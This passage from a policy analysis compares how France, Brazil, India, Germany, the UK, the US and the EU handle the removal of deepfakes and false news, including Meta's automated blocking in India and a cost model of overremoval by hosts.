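In the first case, in May 2019, two Communist politicians, Marie-Pierre Vieu and Pierre Ouzoulias, asked a court to make Twitter remove a post in which the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said that protesters had attacked a Paris hospital. Protesters had entered the grounds, but the attack had not happened as he described it. The court refused. It considered the post exaggerated but not baseless, and saw no sign that bots or paid promotion had spread it.

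Few claimants have used the procedure since, but the case shows that a judge can decide within two days, at least when few other cases are waiting, and that opponents of a government can use such a law against it. It also shows how poor drafting can make the remedy nearly useless. The French test requires artificial spread, but a convincing deepfake of a candidate will often spread because thousands of ordinary users share it by hand. Anyone borrowing the 48-hour hearing would do better to drop that requirement.

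### Electoral authorities and regulators

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court runs elections, writes the detailed campaign rules and judges disputes about them. Ten days before the October 2022 presidential runoff, it gave itself stronger powers against disinformation. Platforms had two hours to obey a removal decision, or one hour around polling day, and faced fines of at least 100,000 reais (about $19,000) for each hour they were late. The court's president could extend a full-court decision to identical content elsewhere without a new complaint.

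In February 2024 the court banned deepfakes in election campaigns. The ban covers synthetic audio and video that creates or alters a person's voice or image to harm or favour a candidate, even if the person agreed. Other synthetic content in campaigns needs a label. A candidate who uses a deepfake can lose the right to stand or, if already elected, lose office. Hosts can be liable if they fail to remove prohibited content promptly.

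This wording avoids one defect of California's AB 2839, which punished only deepfakes that hurt a candidate. It also means the court does not have to establish consent. But the ban is broad, and would probably cover a campaign's accurate AI dub of its own candidate's speech.

The Brazilian model is fast because one institution holds nearly all the power, and critics object to it for the same reason. Three of the electoral court's seven judges also sit on the Supreme Court, which hears constitutional challenges to the electoral court's decisions. The judges have an advantage over ministers because they do not need votes, but they enforce their own rules, some of them written during the campaign. The October 2026 general election was the first presidential contest since the deepfake ban. For someone drafting a similar law, the number of removal orders from that campaign and the share that the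 full court later reversed matter more than the text of the rules.

A regulator with a narrower subject is easier to defend. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, an independent official, can order a host to remove an intimate image, real or altered, within 24 hours. In 2024 the commissioner used a separate power, over online abuse of adults, to order X to remove a post about a transgender man. X blocked the post in Australia and appealed. In July 2025, about fifteen months after the order, a tribunal ruled that the post did not meet the legal definition of abuse and set the order aside. An appeal that takes this long would be decided far too late to matter in an election.

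### The host

Even when an official gives the order, the host often makes its own decision. Meta explains in its report on content restrictions that when a government reports a post that allegedly breaks local law but not the company's rules, the company may block the post in that country alone. Meta says it reviews such requests under its human rights policy and its commitments to the Global Network Initiative, which sets standards for handling government demands.

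This review can lessen the effect of an order. According to Meta's *Case studies*, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded in August 2026 that Threads, Meta's text-based network, limit the distribution of posts about a traffic incident, and Threads risked losing access to the country. Meta found that the posts didn't break its rules. It removed certain topics from its list of trending subjects in Vietnam but left the posts in users' feeds and in search.

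A platform is a poor judge of a government's removal demands when that government is threatening it. Meta restricted two AI-generated videos from India's opposition Congress party that showed Prime Minister Narendra Modi with the businessman Gautam Adani. Digital Watch's *Meta restricts Congress AI videos in India* reports that the company said the videos did not violate its rules. But Delhi Police had sent notices, and Meta warned that it could lose its legal immunity if it ignored them, so in practice the police made the decision.

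### The record of abuse

Lim and Bradshaw's survey for CIMA is the broadest attempt to describe what false-news laws have done to journalists. They started with existing databases, then ran keyword searches on news articles, reports and legislative proposals for 178 countries and territories. For the period from 2011 to 2022, they found 105 laws in 78 countries, and 91 of the laws date from 2016 or later. Bradshaw and Lim's 2025 study with Haque overlaps with much of the survey, so neither work independently confirms the other.

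The main evidence of harm comes from the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group. It recorded 22 journalists in prison on false-news charges between 2011 and 2015, and 225 between 2016 and 2022. The yearly average rose from about four to 32. Of the nearly 400 journalists in prison worldwide in 2022, 39 were held on such charges.

It is harder to say how much of the rise the new laws caused. The committee's census counts people in jail on a single day each year, so it misses anyone released earlier, and a total over several years probably counts long-term prisoners more than once. A few countries also make up much of the count. Egypt accounts for 19 of the 28 journalists the survey lists for 2018, and it had been punishing false news since the 1990s. Iran often uses old defamation laws. The list of 105 laws includes some that have little to do with jailing reporters, such as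 Australia's register of people who act for foreign governments. Lim and Bradshaw acknowledge that the silencing effect is hard to measure.

Russia passed a law against false information about Covid-19 in 2020, and the journalist Aleksandr Pichugin was fined over a Telegram post that linked an Orthodox church to the spread of the virus. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia extended its false-news laws to information about the military and then about practically any government body, and anything that contradicts an official statement can now count as false.

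Turkey created a similar crime in October 2022, after the 2020 social media law that the survey lists. People who spread false information about security, public order or public health can be imprisoned for up to three years if they aim to cause fear and their act could disturb the peace. Two months later, a court jailed the journalist Sinan Aygül pending trial. He had reported an allegation that police officers and soldiers had sexually abused a girl, then withdrawn the story and apologised.

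These prosecutions show how officials tend to interpret the word "false" when nobody independent checks their decisions. They are not a basis for predicting what a removal duty would do in Canada or Denmark, because they punished people for speaking, and most happened in countries that also jail journalists on other charges. A removal power can be abused in the same way, but the abuse is much harder to notice because blocking a post involves no arrest or trial and won't appear in the committee's census.

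### India's synthetic-media rules

India is a direct test of this point because its officials can quickly have content removed, including deepfakes, and it also has contested elections and courts that sometimes rule against the government.

According to Vengattil and Kalra's *What is Modi’s automated takedown law* (2026), for years only two ministries and the courts could order Indian hosts to remove content. The ministries acted under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, on grounds such as national security and public order. Sinha writes in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (2026) that the Supreme Court upheld this power in 2015 because the grounds were narrow and the procedure required written reasons and a chance for the affected speaker to be heard.

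The government then built a second route, which since 2023 has let central and state agencies, including the police, send hosts notices under Rule 3(1)(d) of the Information Technology Rules about content that breaks any law. In October 2024 the home ministry opened Sahyog, a website for sending these notices, and The Wire reports that authorised police officers can use it to send them in bulk. Amendments in force since November 15, 2025 added what Digital India, a government site, calls safeguards to make removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable". They reserve the power for senior officers, who must state the legal basis and the exact address of the content, and they require a monthly review by a more senior official. But the reviewer works for the government that sent the notice, and the person who posted the content still gets no hearing.

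The February 2026 rules added deepfakes. They define synthetic content as audio or visual material that a computer has created or altered so that it appears real and shows a person or event in a way viewers are likely to take as genuine. JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), an analysis by an Indian law firm, lists what services must block, including nonconsensual synthetic intimate images, false documents, and false depictions of a real person or event "in a manner likely to deceive". Services must label everything else that meets the definition, and large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer.

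The final text was better than the draft because the government dropped a requirement that labels cover at least 10 percent of the picture, limited the definition to audio and visual content, and exempted good-faith editing and translation that does not alter the substance. But "likely to deceive" has the same problem as "misleading", and under Rule 3(1)(d) a police officer can interpret the phrase for the host.

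The three-hour limit on official notices has been binding since February 20, 2026, although press reports that August disagreed about whether it was still a proposal. The government published the amending rules, which contain the shorter limit, on February 10 (SCC Online, 2026). The confusion may come from the draft of October 2025, which did not change the deadlines (JSA). The public consultation therefore never covered the shorter limit, the most drastic change. The government's fact-check unit confirmed in August that the February amendment had already cut the limit, according to News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026).

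The February rules also changed large platforms' duty to use automated tools, which has proved at least as important as the deadline. Platforms previously had to "endeavour" to use these tools. The new Rule 4(4) requires them to use the tools to find and block content "exactly identical" to anything they have already removed under Rule 3(1)(d). It also calls for human oversight and regular checks of the tools for accuracy and bias.

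### What made up Meta's 5.44 million restrictions

Meta restricted 5.44 million items on Facebook and Instagram in India between January and June 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Surya and Usmani, in *Blocked, never told why*, put the figure for the first half of 2025 at about 28,000. The 5.44 million includes whole accounts as well as posts, and excludes whatever Meta removed under its own rules.

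*Meta's content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* (Zahra, 2026) lists the subjects that Meta named: online gaming, AI-generated depictions of public figures, threats to India's sovereignty, gender-based harassment, and content promoting hostility between communities. The 54.4 lakh total is therefore not a count of deepfakes, and Meta did not say what share each subject made up.

Meta's total of 5.44 million also isn't a count of government orders. Meta attributes the jump to automated detection of "100% identical copies", and the government's figures support this. Sinha reports that agencies sent about 298,000 web addresses to platforms between March and July. Even if all of them had gone to Meta and fallen within its reporting period, they would make up about 5 percent of the total. Meta's figures for Indonesia also fit this explanation. It restricts content automatically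 there too, and it restricted 20.6 million items in the same six months, over 20 million of them for alleged breaches of gambling law.

But the number of orders also grew steeply. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) reports nearly 200,000 from March to July, compared with 2,300 in the year to October 2025. The News Minute's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds* gives 195,000 for five months. These figures are compatible with 298,000 addresses, because one order can list several. Other platforms saw much smaller rises. Indian government requests to Google rose 61 percent to 4,006 in the first half of 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Digital Content Under Scrutiny* (2026), although this is only loosely comparable with Meta's figures because Google counts requests and Meta counts restricted items.

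The duty to block copies, applied to many more orders, is therefore the most likely cause of most of the rise. The three-hour deadline may have pushed Meta towards automation, but a deadline alone cannot turn one order into dozens of restrictions. The two effects cannot be properly separated because Meta has not published monthly figures or the number of copies per order. It has not published an error rate either, so it is unclear how many of the 5.44 million restrictions correctly matched unlawful posts and how many were mistakes.

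Requiring court orders may not keep the number of restrictions down, and it adds little protection if judges approve whatever the police submit. In the last half-year before the new rules, according to *India*, a page of Meta's transparency report, the company restricted more than 22,000 items under court orders that local police had submitted about AI-generated content on local politicians. Those items account for over half of the 41,357 restrictions in that period, while directions from two ministries and the national cybercrime centre account for about 9,000.

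### Who gets blocked, and what they can do about it

The government's fact-check unit, which was to police news about the government until the Bombay High Court struck down the rule giving it that role, stated in August that most of the unlawful content reported by the national cybercrime centre over two years involved financial fraud, child sexual abuse material or offences against women and children. That may be true of the centre's notices, but states sent about 82 percent of the addresses between March and July, and the unit did not describe what those contained. Business Today (2026) reports that the unit also argued that, with some 600 million Indian users on Meta's services, human moderators cannot review everything and the state cannot leave unlawful posts up.

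There are enough known political cases to cause concern. In July 2026 the Instagram account of the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical movement that had led nationwide protests, became temporarily unavailable in India after a "legal request". On October 11, the day after a protest in Delhi, Instagram restricted a video of police trying to detain a woman who was clinging to a pole. The video had more than 11 million views. Iyer reports that by mid-October the Software Freedom Law Center, an Indian digital rights group, had documented over 200 posts taken down in connection with the protests. People who believe they were censored are the most likely to report removals to the group, so its count cannot show what share of all removals is political.

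Users find it hard to object to a restriction because they rarely know which authority requested it. Meta usually tells them, but not in India or a few other countries, mainly for legal reasons. Surya and Usmani describe an Instagram user, Raman Kumar, who lost a video about quotas for women from disadvantaged castes and tribes. He received no clear explanation, was not told which authority was responsible, and had no way to appeal. Right-to-information requests about notices sent through Sahyog went unanswered.

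Meta has also reportedly connected its systems directly to Sahyog, so that orders take effect without employee review. If so, Meta no longer decides for itself whether to comply with each order. The government called an article about the automation misleading. Meta has good reason to avoid a dispute with the government. In August a parliamentary committee warned that the company could lose its legal immunity unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised for the brief removal of a video of Modi's, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026).

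Three court challenges concern these powers. X challenged Sahyog in the Karnataka High Court and lost in September 2025, but its dispute with the government continues. LiveLaw, a legal news site, challenged the copy-blocking rule after Instagram took down its videos about Supreme Court proceedings. On November 19, 2026, the Delhi High Court asked the other side to respond. Six days later, an official of the Congress party's youth wing filed the third case, against the government and Meta. Meta opposed it on December 3, and the court adjourned until January 18.

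The youth wing's petition concerns posts that Meta restricted between September 29 and November 23, so none of them is in the 5.44 million. They include a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and a tribute to the father of Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader. According to the petition, the posts have nothing in common except Gandhi's name or photograph, and the notices cited an automated system but no order from a court or official. The youth wing concludes that the software catches far more than exact copies. The software may instead have matched a photograph from an earlier blocked post and ignored the new text around it. In either case, it restricted harmless posts without anyone deciding that they should be restricted.

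A drafter can choose different deciders for different kinds of deepfake. A host can act on a complaint about an intimate image without any official ruling. For political deepfakes, an official could order a temporary block, with notice to the person who posted the item, that lapses unless a judge confirms it within 48 hours. At India's rate of nearly 1,300 orders a day, judges could not read every order or hear from everyone whose post was blocked. The police would have to choose which posts to send to a judge, and most of the others would probably stay up.

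## Setting deadlines and penalties without causing overremoval

When a law lets the host decide what to remove, the law's deadline and penalty affect that decision. A host that leaves an unlawful item up may have to pay a fine, whereas removing a lawful one usually does no more than annoy a user. Critics of removal laws have long predicted that this imbalance would cause overremoval, and simple arithmetic shows how large the imbalance must be for them to be right.

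### When removal is the cheaper mistake

Suppose a host has received a complaint about an item and must decide, without investigating further, whether to remove it. Let p be the chance that the item is unlawful, F the penalty the host expects if it keeps an unlawful item, and V its loss if it removes a lawful one. V includes lost advertising, lost goodwill from the user and the risk of a lawsuit.

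If the host keeps the item, its expected loss is p × F. If it removes the item, its expected loss is (1 − p) × V. Removal is cheaper when

p × F > (1 − p) × V

The right-hand side equals V − pV. Adding pV to both sides gives p × (V + F) > V, so the host removes the item when

p > V / (V + F)

If a host that wrongly keeps a post has a 1 percent chance of paying the TAKE IT DOWN Act's maximum penalty of $53,088, F is about $531. If wrongly removing a post costs the host $5 (V), the threshold is 5/536, or just under 1 percent, so the host would remove a post that it considered 98 percent likely to be lawful. If V is $100, the threshold rises to 100/631, or about 16 percent. The 1 percent chance and both values of V are assumptions.

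The formula does not include time, but a deadline limits how much the host can learn about p. The host also needs a reason to find out. Suppose a reported video has a 30 percent chance of being unlawful and V is $5. Removing it unseen costs the host $3.50 on average, while keeping it costs about $159. Even a review that always reached the right answer would save only $3.50, so the host will skip any review that costs more, whether it has a day or a week. With V at $100, the same review is worth up to $70, and the host can afford to pay someone to watch the video and check the facts. Extending the deadline without changing the penalties may therefore do little to prevent overremoval.

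The basic formula omits the cost of review and the host's reputation. Reputation can favor either removing or keeping content, since some advertisers avoid a host known for abuse and some users leave one known for censorship. The formula also assumes a separate penalty for each item, although many laws punish only systemic failure. Under such a law, one more mistake barely changes the host's risk. If it raised the chance of a €50 million fine by one in a million, F would be €50, and with V at €5 the threshold would be about 9 percent. That is much better than 1 percent but still low, and a host that does not know what counts as systemic has to guess how much each mistake raises its chance of a fine.

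### What Germany's NetzDG required

Germany's NetzDG applied to for-profit social networks with at least two million registered users in the country, but not to news media or private messaging services. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) counts 22 existing offences on the law's list. The law's new element was the procedure hosts had to follow when somebody complained.

The *Network Enforcement Act* (2017) gave hosts 24 hours from a complaint to remove or block "manifestly unlawful" content, unless the police agreed to a longer period. Hosts generally had seven days for other unlawful content. Under the law's official explanation, content is manifestly unlawful if no in-depth examination is needed to establish that it is unlawful. Heldt objects that this does not specify when an examination becomes "in depth", so companies had to interpret a term that courts would normally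 define.

The Future of Free Speech (2023), an American think tank, points out that Germany's law explicitly allowed hosts more than seven days when the legality of content depended on facts. Hosts could also send hard cases to an independent self-regulation body, where three lawyers would give an opinion within seven days. Whether a politician really spoke the words in a recording is a question of fact, so the exception would have covered many disputed deepfakes. A mandate that copies only Germany's 24-hour deadline omits the provisions best suited to synthetic media.

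The basic maximum fine was €5 million, which could be multiplied by ten (ARTICLE 19, 2017). ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, warned that such penalties would encourage removal. But the fines for mishandling complaints applied only to systematic failures, not to an honest mistake about one post. There was no fine for removing lawful posts. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish a report every six months with the number of complaints, the number of removals and the staff assigned to the work.

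Parliament changed the law twice in 2021. One amendment let both the complainant and the person who posted an item ask the host to reconsider its decision, and required simpler complaint forms and more informative reports. The other required hosts to report certain suspected crimes to the federal police from February 2022, but a Cologne court suspended that duty for Google and Meta a month later because it conflicted with EU law.

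The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced NetzDG, and Germany implemented it in May 2024 through the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2022/2065* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024). HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, welcomed the act's wider coverage in *Mixed feelings* (2024) but expected setbacks for German users. Unlike NetzDG, the act sets no fixed deadline for handling complaints.

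### The German removal figures

*Germany's NetzDG* (Echikson and Knodt, 2018) examines the first reports, which cover January to June 2018. The study, published by the think tank CEPS, had support from the Counter Extremism Project, which wants platforms to remove extremist content more effectively.

| Service | Items reported | Items removed | Share removed | Removals within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
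| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 10.8% | 93.8% |
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21.2% | 76.4% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27.1% | 93.0% |
| Change.org | 1,257 | 332 | 26.4% | 92.7% |

The YouTube total comes from Heldt. Echikson and Knodt give 241,827, probably because they swapped two digits, since only Heldt's lower number fits the percentage they report.

Echikson and Knodt conclude that the law did not produce a "take down, ask later" approach. The figures count against the strongest predictions of overremoval. Twitter rejected nine in ten complaints, whereas a host with a 1 percent threshold would have removed nearly everything reported to it unless almost all the complaints were baseless. A plausible reason hosts did not remove more is that the law fined only systematic failures, although the reports cannot confirm this.

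Removal rates don't show whether hosts removed the right posts. Suppose two hosts each receive 1,000 complaints, of which 100 concern unlawful posts. One host removes exactly those 100 posts, while the other removes 100 lawful posts and leaves all the unlawful ones up. Both have a removal rate of 10 percent. To tell them apart, someone with legal training has to read a sample of the posts, including those the hosts kept.

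Facebook's figures are especially uninformative. Twitter and YouTube added a NetzDG option to their normal reporting buttons, but Facebook put its form on a separate page several clicks away. Germany later fined Facebook because the form was too hard to find. The form also warned users that a false statement could be punishable, which Heldt thinks may have deterred genuine complaints. Facebook checked every reported post against its own rules first. If a post broke them, Facebook deleted it worldwide and did not count it in its NetzDG report. In the same six months, it blocked 74 items in Germany for incitement to hatred under NetzDG and removed about six million items worldwide under its own hate speech rules. If the law led Facebook to apply its own rules more strictly, any resulting overremoval would be among those six million items, not the 362 in its NetzDG report.

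A few mistakes became public. On January 1, 2018, Twitter and Facebook removed a post about Muslim men by Beatrix von Storch, a far-right member of parliament, and Twitter then suspended the satirical magazine *Titanic* for mocking it. Echikson and Knodt found no further press reports of doubtful removals in the months that followed. But journalists notice when a platform removes a politician's post or suspends a well-known magazine, and are much less likely to hear about an ordinary user's deleted comment.

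Some users sued, which gave Facebook more reason to avoid wrongful removals. In August and September 2018, courts in Munich and Offenburg ruled that it could not delete posts that were legal in Germany, while courts in Dresden and Frankfurt let it enforce its own stricter rules. In the model, V was above zero, but neither Facebook nor its users could say by how much.

Staffing limited how carefully hosts could judge these complaints. Twitter had just over 50 people to handle them, so each person had roughly 40 complaints per working day, or about twelve minutes for each in an eight-hour day. That is enough time to recognise a swastika, but perhaps not to decide whether a caustic post about a local official is an insult under German law.

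### What the deleted comments contained

The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) tracked comments on 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden, 20 in each country. Software collected 1,276,731 comments in June and July 2023, while NetzDG was still in force, and 43,497 of them disappeared within two weeks. Legal experts then assessed whether the deleted comments had broken national law.

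Most of the deleted comments were lawful. The lawful share was 99.7 percent on Facebook and 98.9 percent on YouTube in Germany, 94.6 percent on both in Sweden, and 92.1 percent on Facebook and 87.5 percent on YouTube in France. More than half of all the deleted comments were general expressions of opinion, with no hate speech or personal attack. The Future of Free Speech suggests that the high German figures could reflect NetzDG and that overremoval may be a bigger problem than unlawful content staying up.

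The study has an advantage over the company reports because someone independent reviewed the content. But The Future of Free Speech acknowledges that it could not determine whether a missing comment was deleted by the user who wrote it, the owner of the page, or a platform moderator. It cites Meta's statistics, in which the company itself, rather than users' reports, identified between 88.8 and 94.8 percent of the content it acted on. Those figures leave out comments that page owners or the writers themselves deleted.

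The reason for a deletion is just as uncertain. The lawful comments included spam and gibberish, which any host would delete without a law. A newspaper may also remove a rude but legal comment from its own page to keep the discussion civil, regardless of NetzDG.

The comparison between countries does not isolate the effect of the German law either. Sweden had nothing like NetzDG's deadlines and fines, yet nearly 95 percent of its deleted comments were lawful too, so most of Germany's high share probably has other causes. On YouTube, 11.46 percent of German comments disappeared, against 7.23 percent in France and 4.07 percent in Sweden, as one would expect if NetzDG encouraged removal. But on Facebook, which was subject to the same law, the German rate was only 0.58 percent, about half the French rate of 1.19 percent.

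Neither study settles whether NetzDG caused overremoval. An audit could, if the law required hosts to store removed items for a few months and let independent lawyers review a random sample of complaints without seeing the host's decisions. The auditors could then report the share of lawful posts the host removed and the share of unlawful ones it left up, and the regulator could base fines on both. Germany published removal totals for years without collecting either figure.

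### Why the French court rejected the Avia law

France tried a harsher version of the German model in 2020. The Avia law, named after its sponsor, gave large platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful hate speech and some sexual content after a complaint. It gave all hosts one hour to remove terrorist content or child sexual abuse images after an official notice. More than 60 senators challenged the law before it took effect, and the Constitutional Council struck down both duties on June 18.

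*Französisches Gesetz über illegale Online-Inhalte für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, published by Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, includes an English translation of the ruling, which closely matches the model. The Council noted that operators had to assess every reported item without a judge, against a long list of offences, some of them legally technical and others dependent on the context of a statement. It considered 24 hours "extremely short" for this, especially as a platform might receive many baseless complaints at once. The law's one defence was too unclear to rely on. Each failure, including the first, carried a fine of €250,000.

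If, as before, the chance of paying is 1 percent and a wrongful removal costs €5, F is €2,500 and the threshold is 0.2 percent. The Council did not make this calculation but reached much the same conclusion, that these rules could only encourage platforms to remove whatever users reported, "whether or not it is manifestly unlawful".

The Council rejected the one-hour duty for a different reason. Officials alone decided what was unlawful, an appeal did not suspend their demand, and no host could get a court ruling within an hour. A host that did not comply risked a €250,000 fine, and those responsible risked a year in prison. The Council accepted that the state may suppress terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse, but objected to this procedure.

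Library of Congress' *France* (2020) reports that France's human rights commission had predicted the same over-censorship, because the law set very high fines and left little time to assess a post. President Macron signed what was left of the law six days after the ruling. Its main surviving provision created a specialised court for hate speech.

Short deadlines can still be constitutional in France. In August 2022, the Council upheld a law implementing the EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content, the same deadline as in the Avia law. Unlike the Avia law, the 2022 law lets a host or user challenge an official order in a court that must rule within 72 hours.

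### The UK's 48-hour rule

Britain limited its deadline to intimate images. Section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* amended the Online Safety Act and took effect on June 29, 2026. Hosts must operate "proportionate systems and processes" designed to take down a reported intimate image as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours. The duty extends to copies the host identifies as the same or substantially the same, and search services have an equivalent duty. Hanson (2026) described the 48 hours as a "backstop" in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, so a host that can act sooner should do so.

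The complainant must declare in good faith that the image was shared without consent and that they are the person shown or are acting for that person. They must also give contact details and enough information for the host to find the image. The deadline does not apply if the host considers the content not to be an unlawfully shared intimate image, or considers that the complainant has no right to act for the person shown.

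These exceptions, and the focus on systems, make it safer for a host to reject a doubtful complaint. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act sets the same 48-hour deadline but gives hosts less reason to refuse. It protects a host that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, but doesn't similarly protect a host that refuses in good faith. This lowers V without changing F.

The British penalties are still heavy. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its global revenue (Ofcom, 2026). According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), disobeying an Ofcom decision that imposes requirements on intimate images is also a crime. That offence applies only after Ofcom has investigated and told the company what to do, so a moderator's first mistake cannot trigger it.

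Ofcom said in September that it would consult by the end of 2026 on how its codes should reflect the new limit, so it is too early to know how often hosts get these decisions wrong. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) says that ministers may later require more evidence from complainants to balance quick protection against fairness to other users.

When it announced the rule, the UK government said that intimate-image abuse should be treated as severely as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. That is reasonable as a statement about harm, but the three are not equally easy to judge. The legality of an adult's intimate image depends on consent, which a moderator cannot see in the image, while a sexual image of a child is illegal regardless of consent.

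### Comparing the deadlines

The table includes two laws that never took full effect, because drafters still cite them.

| Law | Content | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | Terrorist content | Order from a national authority | 1 hour |
| France, Avia law (never took effect) | Terrorist content; child sexual abuse images | Official notice | 1 hour |
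| France, Avia law (never took effect) | Manifestly unlawful hate speech and some sexual content | Complaint | 24 hours |
| India, IT Rules | Any unlawful content | Government or court notice | 3 hours |
| Australia, eSafety powers | Intimate images | Regulator's order | 24 hours |
| Germany, NetzDG (replaced in 2024) | Manifestly unlawful content | Complaint | 24 hours |
| Germany, NetzDG (replaced in 2024) | Other unlawful content | Complaint | Generally 7 days, longer for questions of fact |
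| UK, Crime and Policing Act | Intimate images | Report by or for the person shown | 48 hours |
| US, TAKE IT DOWN Act | Intimate images | Request by or for the person shown | 48 hours |
| California, AB 2655 (blocked by a court) | Deceptive election content | User's report | 72 hours |
| EU Digital Services Act | Any illegal content | Notice | "Timely", no fixed hours |

Nearly all the shortest time limits start with an official order. By then an authority has decided that the item is unlawful, and the host only has to find and block it. After a complaint, the host has to make that decision itself, so the one-hour rule for terrorist content is a poor precedent for a one-hour limit on complaints. Echikson and Knodt thought the German experience suggested that one hour was feasible for terrorist content, but their figures count removals within 24 hours and do not show how many took less than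 one hour.

A small host with nobody on duty at night may struggle even to carry out an order. The EU regulation partly allows for this by requiring an authority to explain the procedure at least 12 hours before sending a host its first order. It also reserves its highest fines, up to 4 percent of global turnover, for systematic or persistent failure to comply.

### What a host can judge in hours

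Moderators can recognize some unlawful content almost immediately. Google told Echikson and Knodt that it supported a limit of less than 24 hours for obviously illegal material such as child sexual abuse images, but wanted more leeway for insults and defamation, with judges making the final decision in difficult cases. Google has an interest in lighter duties, but the distinction is sound because defamation often depends on whether an allegation is true, which a moderator cannot determine within a day.

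A 48-hour limit suits intimate-image complaints because the complainant supplies the evidence about consent and nobody has to wait for a forensic test. Some complaints will be malicious, for example from someone who wants to drive a consenting adult performer off a site, but most are likely to be valid, so a host that removes the image quickly will usually be right.

A moderator can usually check the link in a cloned-voice scam advertisement the same day. If the host is unsure, it can suspend the advertisement while it asks the advertiser for proof. A wrongful suspension of a day or two costs an honest business some sales but does not silence anyone. A moderator can also quickly check a fake announcement that gives the wrong polling date, since the right date is on an official website.

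A disputed recording of a candidate takes much longer to assess. The campaign may say it is fake, and the person who posted it may not have the original. Detection software may give only a probability, and even a confirmed fake may be a lawful parody. The host might start with a 30 percent estimate that the recording is unlawful and need several days to be confident either way. If the law demands a decision within 24 hours and fines the host for each failure to remove unlawful content, that 30 percent is enough for the host to remove the recording, whether or not it is real.

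A fixed deadline for removing reported items is a poor choice for political deepfakes because candidates would soon learn to exploit it. A candidate caught on a genuine tape two days before the vote could report it as a deepfake, and the host would have a financial reason to take it down. A law could instead require the host to start its review within hours and ask the poster for the source, and punish only hosts that repeatedly ignore complaints. A campaign that needs a recording removed before polling day can ask a judge to order it.

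## Designing the complaint procedure

Much of the effect of a notice-and-removal law depends on its complaint procedure. A demanding form keeps out some false complaints but also some victims. Suppose a nurse finds a synthetic nude of herself on a large social network, posted by an account she doesn't recognise. She would face quite different complaint procedures in the United States and the European Union.

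### The report under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) lets only the person shown, or someone she has authorised, request removal. A colleague who spots the image cannot trigger the 48-hour removal deadline without her authorisation. The request must be in writing and include a signature, contact details and enough information for the host to find the image. It must also briefly state her good-faith belief that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information she has. She does not have to prove her identity, swear an oath or name the law that the post breaks. According to the FTC's guide for businesses, she does not need an account on the service.

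The host must remove the image as soon as possible, and at most 48 hours after receiving a "valid" request. The Act does not clearly define "valid". ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), an American law firm's analysis, offers two plausible readings. Either the request only has to contain everything on the list, or the image must also be an intimate one published without consent. The first reading leaves the host nothing to investigate, but under the second a moderator may have two days to settle a dispute between former partners over what they agreed to. A cautious host will remove the image whenever the request is complete, because that satisfies both readings.

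The platform must also look for "known identical copies" within the same 48 hours, so the nurse doesn't have to report each one. A cropped or mirrored version probably doesn't count as identical, and she would have to file another report to have it removed.

The Act protects good-faith removals only if they rest on facts or circumstances from which the unlawful publication "is apparent". ZwillGen reads this as requiring some assessment of the facts, so the protection is most certain when the violation is obvious. A host that removed every reported image without looking at it might not qualify. A host that rejects an obviously false request still has some defence, because the FTC can act only against a failure to "reasonably comply".

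The Act gives the person who posted the image no role. The host does not have to tell the poster about the request, give reasons or hear the poster's side, and the Act provides no counter-notice. These omissions do no injustice to whoever made the nurse's deepfake, but they matter more to an adult performer who loses her own video because a stalker filed a request in her name. She can appeal only if the host chooses to allow it.

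The Act's removal duty also covers more content than its criminal offense. Publishing an adult's intimate image is a crime only if, among other conditions, it causes or is intended to cause harm and the content is not a matter of public concern. The removal section does not repeat those conditions. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a critical legal analysis, warns that the removal system may extend to a broader range of content. For example, a newsworthy photograph of a naked protester could be legal to publish but still subject to a removal request.

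### The same report in Europe

If the nurse lives in Ireland, either she or her colleague can send a notice under the EU's Digital Services Act, which allows anyone to do so. The notice must explain why the image is illegal, give its exact location and normally include the sender's name and email address. It must also state the sender's good-faith belief that it is accurate and complete. The explanation takes more effort than the American form because the nurse has to connect the image to a law, and the relevant law is mostly national. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm to the person shown, but they have until June 2027 to comply.

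The host confirms receipt and must decide promptly, carefully and objectively. A notice counts as giving the host knowledge of illegal content only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A host with that knowledge must act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability. The pressure to remove content therefore depends on how clearly illegal it is, whereas an American host faces that pressure whenever the complaint form is complete.

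If the host removes the image, it must normally send the person who posted it a statement of reasons. The statement covers the facts, the law or company rule the host relied on, any use of automation, and how to contest the decision. The host may reveal who complained only if strictly necessary.

The poster then has at least six months to appeal to the host free of charge, and the host cannot leave the decision to software alone. If the host had refused to remove the image, the nurse could have used the same appeal. Either of them can also go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the host usually pays for the process, but the decision does not bind the host. Either of them can also go to court at any point. Small companies are generally exempt from the appeal and dispute-body duties, though they still have to accept notices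 and give reasons.

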